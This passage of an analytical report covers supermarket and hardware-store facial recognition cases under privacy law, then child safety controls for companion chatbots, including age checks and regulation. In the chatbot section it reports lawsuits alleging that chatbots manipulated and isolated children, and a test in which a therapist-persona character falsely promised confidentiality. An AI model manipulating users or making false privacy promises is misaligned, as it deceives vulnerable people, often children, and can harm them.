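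When events are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce far more wrong alerts than correct ones. Suppose the software had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent faces, which a supplier could advertise as 99.99% accuracy. Over the whole trial, it would have raised about 22,600 wrong alerts and 1,208 correct ones, so 95% of alerts would have been wrong. A retailer therefore can't judge a system by its accuracy figure without also estimating how many listed people enter its shops.

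The trial counted many scans of the same person, so there were more alerts per visit than per scan. If the cameras scanned each shopper ten times per visit, for example, there was one alert for every 13,000 visits. An unconfirmed alert may also have been correct, because the person may have left before anyone could check.

Longer watchlists also produce more wrong alerts. Foodstuffs gave each store its own watchlist and did not let stores share them. If all 25 stores had pooled their lists, the system would have compared each shopper's face with about 25 times as many others, and a store might have had 75 wrong alerts a month instead of three. Some offenders visit several stores, so correct alerts would have risen too. But even if correct alerts had doubled to 14 a month, only 16% of all alerts would have been right.

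During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5%. These percentages measure how alike two faces look to the software, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A 90% threshold therefore doesn't mean that at most a tenth of alerts are wrong, and how often an alert is right depends on who is in the shop. Raising the threshold reduces wrong alerts but makes the system miss more listed people. Nobody knows how many it missed, because a missed match leaves no record.

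### The three steps of the proportionality test

Even when facial recognition is accurate, a shop still has to decide whether to scan its customers. Australian and New Zealand privacy law does not ban the practice outright, and the EU's ban on live facial recognition in public covers only the police, so the decision depends on whether the intrusion is justified in the particular setting.

In Australia, a face image used for automatic identification is sensitive information, and a company normally needs consent to collect it. A sign at the door doesn't generally count as consent. Retailers therefore rely on exceptions for serious threats to safety and for unlawful activity, which require a reasonable belief that collecting the information is necessary. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator,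 applies to shops the same three questions that critics of Amsterdam's model raised:

1. **Suitability.** Recognising faces is not enough, because an alert does little good if nobody can respond in time.
2. **Alternatives.** Guards, better cameras or court orders against known offenders count if they would be practical and effective, even if they would not work as well as facial recognition.
3. **Proportionality.** The benefits have to outweigh the loss of privacy for everyone whom the system scans. Scanning every customer would be out of proportion to misconduct that involves neither violence nor a repeated pattern.

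Sometimes legislators do this weighing themselves. South Australia requires venues with more than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. If another state's law only requires venues to exclude barred gamblers, they can't rely on that duty to justify facial recognition, according to the OAIC, because the law has to authorise the technology explicitly or directly entail its use.

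Somebody has to define the problem before any of the three steps, and the definition can determine the result. If the problem is violence in shops, then guards, locked cabinets and better exits are all alternatives to facial recognition. If the problem is that known offenders keep coming back, hardly anything except facial recognition will work, because a guard who was off duty last time won't recognise them.

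### Foodstuffs North Island

Foodstuffs North Island defined its problem as repeat offending. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says that repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded retail crime in the stores with the technology between 2023 and 2025. Stores had tried more guards, staff training, layout changes and, in smaller shops, fog cannons, which fill a room with thick mist. The company rejected weapon detectors and "smart" cameras because they don't identify people who have offended before.

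New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, found in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the law. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras captured everyone, but thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. The main ones were these:

- The system deleted images without a match almost at once, and 99.999% of scans within a minute.
- Staff could list only people who had behaved in a seriously harmful way, particularly violent offenders.
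- They could not list anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable.
- Two trained people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.
- Only authorised staff had access, and nobody could use the images to train software.

Webster had recommended the trial, and his office had commented on the safeguards beforehand, so he was partly judging his own advice. That may have made him more likely to approve the trial, but his early involvement also gave shoppers better protection than waiting for complaints would have.

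#### The shoppers whom staff misidentified

Staff still approached nine shoppers whom they had misidentified, and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *New Zealand* (2025). If those nine were in addition to the 534 unconfirmed alerts, the checks stopped about 98% of the wrong alerts. Human review did much better here than the experiments on automation bias among radiologists would suggest. One reason may be that staff could see the pair of pictures that produced the alert. But the count includes only the mistakes that came to light, so it may leave out shoppers whom a guard followed around the store without their knowing.

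IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes an April 2024 case in which staff mistook a Māori mother for a thief the store had banned. Before the trial, the commissioner's office had warned that such systems produce more false matches for women and people of colour, and that this one had not been trained on New Zealand's population. Commissioner Webster later found that he could not be "completely confident" that the technology had dealt with bias, including against Māori and Pacific people. He made human checks a condition of using it and told the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy.

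In a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen responded to news coverage that presented the benefits as outweighing the concerns, and argued that the inquiry's report contained serious accuracy problems. Wider use would expose more people to such errors, even if the error rate stayed low.

#### How much harm the system prevented

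An independent evaluator estimated that the trial reduced serious harm by 16% and prevented about 115 serious events. Those figures imply that the evaluator expected about 720 events without the system, and that about 605 took place. The 720 is the least certain figure, because nobody can count events that would have happened without the system. The reduction would be 7% if the true number were 650, and 23% if it were 790. Foodstuffs North Island gives no margin of error.

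Offenders may also have gone elsewhere. Recorded harmful events across all of the company's stores rose by 5.9% in 2025. This doesn't prove that offenders moved, since crime may have been rising anyway. A fall in harmful events at the stores with cameras benefits the public less if the same people offended at neighbouring stores instead.

Later results are somewhat weaker. From the start of the trial to early July 2026, the evaluator estimates that the system reduced serious harm by 13% and avoided 369 serious incidents. Excluding the 115 avoided during the trial leaves 254 over roughly 22 months, or fewer than 12 a month, compared with about 16 a month during the trial. This comparison is rough because the number of stores using the system may have changed. The estimated reductions were larger for less serious offences, at 23% for shoplifting and 31% for breaches of bans. The company argues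 that theft often leads to violence, but the justification for scanning everyone was to reduce serious harm, for which the measured benefit is smallest.

#### Use since the trial

The stores have kept the system and raised the threshold again, to 93%. The current watchlist rules cover verbal assault, property damage and theft of high-value items as well as violence. Offenders can stay on the list for up to two years, and people who helped them can stay on it for three months.

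Someone who thinks the listing is wrong can email a request for removal, but staff at the store can refuse. The head office audits these decisions, and stores review their lists every quarter. These checks offer some protection, but the person still has to appeal to the shop that accused them.

Each safeguard has a drawback. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* describes a separate trial by Foodstuffs South Island in three Christchurch supermarkets. The company calls teenagers its worst repeat offenders but still leaves them off the watchlist. This protects children from a label that could stay with them, but it also means staff get no warning about some of the people most likely to cause trouble.

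### Bunnings: the same facts, two answers

Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 stores in New South Wales and Victoria between November 2018 and November 2021. The system compared customers with a database of people whom the company linked to violence, organised theft or similar conduct. If there was no match, it deleted the customer's data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* announced privacy commissioner Carly Kind's 2024 finding that Bunnings had broken the law by capturing the faces of probably hundreds of thousands of people. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider such decisions from scratch, reversed the central part of her ruling on 4 February 2026. An OAIC news release from July dates the tribunal's decision to March, but OAIC's own guide gives February, and OAIC published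 a response on the day. The March date may come from Kind's statement that she had not appealed, which Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision* dates to 5 March.

Kind and the tribunal both assessed suitability, alternatives and proportionality, but they differed in what they included in each step. The table draws on *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the law firm KWM, and *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* by Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026).

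| | Commissioner | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | All retail crime in the stores, including by first-time offenders | Repeat offending by known people |
| What "necessary" demands | A strict standard | Reasonable grounds for believing the system necessary |
| Alternatives | Bunnings chose the most intrusive option | Nothing else could identify repeat offenders |
| The intrusion | It reached everyone who entered | Significant, but limited by almost instant deletion |
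| Notice and governance | Breach | Breach |

How effective the system looked depended largely on which problem it was meant to solve, and people disagreed about that. It looks weak against retail crime as a whole, because most offenders weren't in the database, but effective and almost irreplaceable against known offenders who come back. The tribunal accepted that the system could identify only a fairly small share of all offenders, but thought it valuable to get those people out of the store before anything happened.

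The tribunal also applied a test that was easier for Bunnings to meet. According to KWM, it had to decide only whether the company could reasonably hold its view, not whether facial recognition was objectively necessary or whose view was more persuasive. So someone can accept the ruling and still think Bunnings made the wrong choice, a point missing from headlines that call it a win for facial recognition.

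AAP's *Crime entitled Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data* reports that a store manager in Box Hill, Melbourne, estimated that his team faced threats or abuse every two to three days. Bunnings calculated that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its losses from theft. The tribunal noted that the stores are large, have several entrances, allow vehicles inside and keep axes and drills within reach. Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026) uses the tribunal's image of a sledgehammer and a nut to explain that the tribunal considered the crime more serious than Kind had allowed and the technology less heavy-handed.

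The tribunal's approach seems defensible for violence by known people. If a man has threatened a worker twice, the worker has a strong claim to a warning when he comes back. But retailers may learn to describe every problem as one of recognising people, which would rule out the alternatives by definition. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warns that the decision could lead to unrestrained use of the technology. The OAIC's updated guide partly addresses this worry by telling retailers that an alternative doesn't need to match facial recognition like for like.

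#### What Bunnings got wrong

The tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly. Its signs mentioned video surveillance and, later, surveillance that "may include facial recognition". Its privacy policies did not mention the technology. Bunnings argued that publicity would tip off offenders, but the tribunal replied that knowing about the cameras could deter them. A clear sign would have cost little and served both privacy and safety.

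Bunnings had also started without a formal, written assessment of the privacy risks. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* lists the steps Bunnings took instead, including legal advice, staff training and access controls, but the tribunal did not think these piecemeal steps were enough. It is slightly odd that a company could reasonably believe a system was proportionate without a written assessment of its risks. The tribunal seems to have given a lot of weight to the design, which happened to be good.

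Bunnings is preparing to introduce facial recognition across its Australian stores in phases, and promises to complete a privacy impact assessment first. It already spends over $10 million a year on security and plans to install entry and exit gates at 70 sites. The tribunal based its reasons on evidence about a few dozen stores in two states several years ago. A small, quiet branch with one entrance may have a much weaker case for using the technology, and the OAIC advises retailers to assess such stores separately.

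### Kmart: everyone's face for a few refunds

Kmart wanted to catch people who take goods from the shelf and "return" them for money. *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025) describes a facial recognition pilot that began in one store in June 2020, grew to 28 stores and ended in July 2022. Cameras took five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter. If somebody asked for a refund without a receipt, staff could find footage of them arriving, presumably to see whether they had carried the item in.

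This purpose made the system more intrusive than the one at Bunnings. Kmart might need a customer's picture when they reached the counter, so it couldn't delete it within milliseconds. It stored images of everyone who came in, including the many who never asked for a refund. It also shared its list of suspected fraudsters among the stores in the pilot.

On suitability, Kind accepted that the system could detect some kinds of refund fraud but not others. The amount of fraud it prevented was small compared with the estimated fraud, and minimal compared with Kmart's annual revenue of $9.2 billion. The figures are blacked out in the published decision, so outsiders can't check how small the amount was. Kmart fairly pointed out that lockdowns and masks had disrupted the pilot, but Kind found that the results were no better in 2022.

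Kmart had more trouble defending its choice over the alternatives. It argued that an alternative should count only if it was practicable and as effective as facial recognition. Kind rejected the equal-effectiveness test and listed several options: moving the returns counter to the entrance, putting electronic tags on goods, hiring more loss-prevention staff, or requiring a receipt and identification. She found no evidence that Kmart had compared them beforehand, beyond the experience of its senior managers. Kmart's compliance checklist called for a comparison, but according to the notes, the previous team "did not hand over any assessments".

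The alternatives also had drawbacks. In August 2024 Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns, and a senior manager stated that aggression towards staff had risen significantly as a result. Kind replied that refusing a refund can lead to conflict however staff reach the decision, and that a counter at the entrance would leave them less fraud to detect. She may be right, but nobody had tested this, and staff would face the consequences if she were wrong.

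Kind concluded that Kmart could not reasonably have believed it proportionate to scan thousands of innocent people for so little benefit. A system that scanned people only at the returns counter and compared them only with the list of suspected fraudsters might have had a better chance of being found proportionate. Kmart would have lost the footage of customers arriving, but shoppers who weren't returning anything would have kept their privacy.

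### Rite Aid: when nobody checks the matches

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of US stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot shoplifters and other troublemakers. In 2023 the FTC, the federal agency that polices unfair business practices, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid settled, so the account below is made up of the agency's allegations, not court findings.

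The watchlist held tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or asked its suppliers whether they had. It did not track how many matches were false, and it trained staff badly. Even after it bought software with a button for reporting bad matches, it did not make sure that staff used it.

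Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers with people whom the company had listed for incidents thousands of miles away, and flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Such errors are expected when stores share a long list of blurry pictures. Employees followed customers, searched them, called the police and accused people of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

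Besides the five-year ban, the proposed order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If the company uses a similar system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist and answer their complaints in writing. The ban is a blunt control, but a promise of better training would have offered little assurance because the company had ignored its own rules for reporting bad matches.

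### What decided each case

| Retailer | Purpose | Evidence of need | Main strengths and failings | What weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs North Island | Repeat violence and other serious harm | Incident records and a monitored trial | Short local lists, two checks, fast deletion | Safeguards |
| Bunnings | Repeat violence and serious theft | Incident records and testimony from staff and experts | Almost instant deletion, but poor notice and no formal assessment | Violence in the stores |
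| Kmart | Refund fraud | Estimated losses, with little fraud prevented | Stored every visitor's face; alternatives barely explored | Purpose and alternatives |
| Rite Aid | Shoplifting and other wrongdoing | Not central to the case | Bad images, no testing, poorly trained staff | Misidentified customers |

With four cases under three countries' laws, nobody can cleanly isolate one cause. The FTC, for instance, examined only whether Rite Aid had used facial recognition with reasonable care, not whether the company needed it. A few comparisons are still informative.

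Foodstuffs and Rite Aid both wanted to recognise people who had caused trouble before. Foodstuffs used good pictures, kept a separate list for each store and had two people check each match. Rite Aid did none of this, and a better reason for scanning would not have helped the customers its staff searched. Safeguards can't make up for a weak purpose either. Kmart argued that its security measures and automatic deletion had limited the intrusion, but Kind still thought refund fraud was too small a reason to scan everyone.

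Bunnings and Kmart make a closer pair, because Wesfarmers owns both and supplied Kmart's internal rules for facial recognition. Kind ruled against both chains, but their verdicts now differ, partly because only Bunnings has had its case reconsidered on appeal so far. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that violence justifies the technology and fraud doesn't.

Outside the Rite Aid case, the risk of misidentifying people carried less weight than one might expect. In the Bunnings case, the tribunal was satisfied that human checks dealt with that risk. If the Foodstuffs estimates are right, the trial prevented about 13 serious incidents for each shopper whom staff wrongly approached. Many people would accept that trade-off, particularly checkout workers. It would seem less fair if the wrongly approached shoppers were mostly Māori or Pacific, but nine cases are far too few to tell whether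 they are. Shoppers also can't easily avoid the risk, because everybody has to buy food and some towns may have only one affordable supermarket.

According to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, the share of Australians who see facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. The tribunal is due to hear Kmart's case in early 2027. If it asks only whether Kmart's belief was reasonably open, as it did with Bunnings, Kmart's failure to compare alternatives may matter more than the kind of crime it was trying to stop.

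## Companion chatbots used by children and teenagers

A chatbot company that wants to treat children differently first has to find out which of its users are children, and it can't see them. Foodstuffs kept everyone under 18 off its watchlists, but its staff could look at a shopper to guess their age.

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company. It plays a friend, a partner or a film character, and keeps talking for as long as the user likes. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, is the best-known service. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can play the same role if a user wants them to.

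A control that suits a 35-year-old may not suit a 13-year-old using the same chatbot. A legislature needs a strong reason to interfere with an adult's choice to spend every evening with a chatbot partner. Children are usually worse at noticing when a conversation is doing harm, and adults already make many choices of this kind for them. A reminder and a helpline number may therefore be enough for most adults, while reasonable people have argued for barring minors from open-ended chat completely. Age is only a rough guide to vulnerability, though, and families have also sued OpenAI over the deaths of adults.

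### What the lawsuits allege

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Garcia blamed her son's long and intimate conversations with the service's characters. Families in other states also sued, alleging that chatbots had manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content and violence.

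No court decided whether these claims were true. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the case ended in October. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which reviews court records and appears on an app company's website, found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

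Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court had ruled on the states' claims by late October.

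The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots caused these deaths. But a deployer can choose controls without knowing this, because the alleged harm is irreversible and the people at risk are children.

### How many children use chatbots

Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, largely because US privacy law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from younger children. Many younger children use them anyway. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one.

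*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

Neither survey measures how many minors use chatbots as companions. Common Sense Media's figures include children who only wanted help with homework, and Gallup's include adults. *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (Gallagher, 2025) reports on an earlier Common Sense Media survey that comes closer. The figure in the title is for Americans aged 13 to 17.

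The two uses are also hard to separate. Most children in the 2026 survey said they used chatbots for homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). A rule that covers only apps sold as companions would therefore miss some of the conversations that worry parents most.

### What the link with loneliness can show

Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new school, may cause both. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings which of these explanations is right.

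Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. In short experiments, however, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both results could be right, since a chat can comfort someone in the short term and still take up time they would have spent with friends.

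In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, a design that can separate cause from coincidence. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). They also met more people in person, and were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

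But 84% of the participants mainly used AI for productivity, so the trial is weak evidence about companions. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. None of this research measures suicide, which is too rare for a study of a few hundred people to detect. The loneliness studies therefore add little to the case for protecting minors from the worst harms, which rests on individual cases and on how the products work.

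### Reminders and crisis referral

The easiest control to implement is reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has required regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

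The three-hour interval looks too long for most children. In Common Sense Media's survey, children who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it, so a typical child would never see the second reminder. The heaviest users would see it, and they may need it most. But a reminder only corrects the false belief that a character is human, and that belief may not be the problem, because many teenagers become attached to characters they know are software.

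Crisis referral means the service looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and points the user to a helpline. California requires every operator to have and publish a procedure for this. Character.AI announced further measures of this kind in 2026, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

The service can set a low alert threshold because a false positive only shows somebody a phone number they didn't need, whereas a false alert in a shop can lead to a public accusation. The case for a low threshold is weaker if the alert goes to a parent or the police, because a mistake then exposes a private conversation.

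The main weakness of these safeguards is that they can miss signs of risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its latest model at the time responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a serious limitation for a companion that people talk to for hours.

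### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued the company. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and memory. The parent can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and human reviewers detect signs of serious distress. Character.AI had introduced a weaker version that March, a weekly email showing how long a teenager had used the service and which characters they had talked to.

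OpenAI's parental controls, which link a parent's account to a teenager's, suit families where the parent has time to set them up and the teenager agrees. They don't protect a child whose parents don't know about the account. A teenager can also open a second account with a false age or unlink the accounts, though OpenAI tells the parent if the accounts are unlinked.

Parental controls can also harm some children. If a teenager tells a chatbot about violence at home or about being gay in a hostile family, an alert may go to the person they are afraid of. A company could reduce this risk by letting the teenager name another trusted adult. But Gallup found that young people without friendships of any kind were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, so some of the most isolated teenagers would have nobody to name.

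### Finding out who is a minor

Controls meant only for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. Most services begin by asking for a date of birth. This takes users almost no effort and collects little data, but a child can get past it by entering a false date. Common Sense Media concludes from its figures that age gates don't appear to be working. Some of the children may have used a parent's account, which asking for age at sign-up wouldn't prevent either.

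Age prediction estimates a user's age from how they use the service. OpenAI began rolling it out in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, or if its prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers. Adults can get the full version back by giving an outside company a selfie or an identity document.

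For illustration, suppose a service has a million users and 10% are minors, and its system flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults:

- 90,000 minors get the teenagers' version, and 10,000 do not
- 45,000 adults also get it, and have to prove their age to leave it

A third of the flags would be wrong, and a higher alert threshold would spare adults only by missing more minors.

Software can also estimate age from a photograph of the face. When NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average on visa photographs, and error rates were almost always higher for women. If those errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 3.9 years (3.1 × 1.25), with these results:

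| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 30% |
| 25 | 1% | 90% |

Newer programs may do better, but raising the pass mark will still keep out more minors and require more young adults to show a document.

Checking an identity document is the most accurate way to verify a user's age if the document belongs to that user. A child can pass with a parent's card unless the service compares the card's photograph with a live picture of the user. Document checks also burden people who have no identity documents, and they discourage adults who want to discuss their health or sexuality without giving their name.

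### Three ways of protecting minors

Character.AI made the most drastic choice by removing open-ended chat for users under 18. It announced the change in October 2025 and completed it by 25 November. Minors could still make stories and videos with characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age model with outside checks that could involve a selfie or a document. Giella quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

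| | Character.AI | OpenAI | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protection | Anyone the service judges to be under 18 | Anyone who says they are under 18, or whom the system can't confidently place above it | Everyone for crisis referral; known minors for the rest |
| What changes for a minor | No open-ended chat | Chat continues, with limits on sexual, romantic and violent role play and on self-harm content | Regular reminders and limits on sexual content |
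| Who bears the burden | Minors who valued the chats, and misjudged adults | Misjudged adults | Mostly the operators |
| Main weakness | Minors who pass as adults get everything | The same, and risky conversations can still get past the filters | An operator that doesn't know a user's age has fewer duties |

Closing chat to minors has a clear advantage over filtering it, because it doesn't depend on recognising a harmful conversation among millions of harmless ones. OpenAI said its safeguards were less reliable in long emotional conversations. Closing chat also removes the hazard for minors, which is the top level of the hierarchy safety engineers use to rank controls, while reminders are close to the bottom.

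Closing chat to minors hurts those who were benefiting from it. A shy 16-year-old may have used a character to practise difficult conversations, and losing a companion suddenly can be distressing even if having one was a bad idea. If lonely children seek out chatbots, as the 12-month study suggests adults do, closing chat takes away a source of comfort without reducing their loneliness.

The better choice probably depends on what else the product does. Character.AI's main attraction was open-ended talk with invented people, so minors lost little else when the company removed it for them. Closing ChatGPT to minors would also stop them from using it as a tutor, and limits on romantic role play target the riskier use more precisely. This would be a reason to accept OpenAI's approach for a general assistant, even if Character.AI was right about companions.

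California's law is the weakest of the three for minors because several duties apply only if the operator knows the user is one. A company that carefully checks ages therefore takes on more duties than one that never asks. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, should narrow this gap by requiring operating systems to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age range to apps. But it relies on truthful answers, so it may work well if a parent sets up the device and badly if the child does.

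### What regulators require

The United States had no single national rule for companion chatbots when California passed its law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and try to limit it, but it didn't require them to adopt any particular control.

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the same day he signed SB 243, saying that such broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. The disagreement was about how much chatbots benefit minors as well as how dangerous they are.

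Australia regulates the content of companion chatbots' conversations with children and requires age checks where they are needed to enforce those rules. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, these services must keep children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A service that doesn't produce such material has less reason to check ages, so companies have an incentive to make the product safer for everyone.

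The EU AI Act requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with an AI, and it bans exploiting vulnerabilities, including those due to age, but neither rule specifically requires an age check. Data protection law has had more effect in at least one case. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to verify ages even though it said it excluded minors. In a non-binding resolution that November, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parents able to allow use from 13.

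### Age checks and everyone else's data

The main objection to age checks is that a service has to examine adults to identify children. If the service in the example above checked documents for all million users, it would collect 900,000 documents from adults. If it used age prediction first, followed by a document check, it would ask at most 135,000 people for proof of age, of whom 45,000 would be adults, but it would still have to analyse how all million users behave.

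Identity documents can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had breached an outside supplier and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which they had submitted to dispute decisions about their age. Adults who appeal a wrong age prediction face the same kind of risk. A service can reduce this risk by deleting the image immediately after the check. The European Commission has published a prototype app that proves a person is over 18 without telling the service who they are, though the person still has to show someone a document once.

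Conversations can be more sensitive than documents, as became clear when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The sale included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data also included risk scores for users the company had flagged. If those scores came from safety checks, a control meant to protect users had created another sensitive record about them.

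Users had reason to expect their conversations to stay private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the successful bidder. It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users' information would transfer with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, but that under-18 accounts and associated data would not. The states had asked the court to exclude at least the children's conversations. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

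This exclusion can protect only children the company has identified as minors. If a 12-year-old claimed to be 20 and no later check caught it, their chats would go to the buyer along with the adults'. Age checks create a privacy risk for adults, but they can also protect children's privacy, a benefit the usual argument about them leaves out.

### Moving to less careful services

Strict controls on one service may also drive teenagers to another with weaker safeguards. The best evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied US states that had introduced these checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

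The study measured searches rather than visits, and it could not separate minors from adults, some of whom were probably avoiding the check to protect their privacy. Teenagers may also be less willing to switch companions than pornography sites, because one who is attached to a character may not want a substitute. But switching is easy, and a small service with no age checks may have no crisis referral either. If half the minors who left a careful service moved to one that was three times as dangerous, the total harm would rise.

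The risk of displacement is a good reason to apply basic protections to every service and every user, as California does with crisis referral. It is also a reason to use the lightest age check that works, as the second step of the proportionality test would require. Demanding an identity document from everyone who wants help with an essay would be hard to justify. A strong check seems reasonable for a service that offers sexual or romantic role play, because a child missed by the check could suffer greater harm there, and an adult who objects can still use an ordinary assistant.

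### What happened after the changes

There seems to be no public evidence that shows whether any of these changes reduced self-harm, distress or loneliness among minors. Common Sense Media's survey came out almost a year after Character.AI closed its chats and nine months after OpenAI began predicting users' ages. It suggests that many children under 13 still get access to chatbots, but it did not measure whether they were safer.

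Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't show that protecting minors ruins a business. Its chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

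Character.AI closed chat to all minors within a month, which left no comparison group for studying the effects. If it had closed chat for a randomly chosen half first and for the rest two months later, researchers could have compared the two groups' loneliness and sleep, and asked how many had moved to another service. Some parents would object to leaving half the children exposed for longer, a serious concern if the product is as dangerous as the lawsuits allege. The concern is weaker for milder controls such as reminders, where a company could randomly vary the interval between one and three hours.

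From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rising number could mean that detection has improved or that more users are in distress, and it doesn't show how many people the system missed. Reviewing a random sample of conversations without a referral would help estimate how many were missed, but someone would have to read private chats, including children's.

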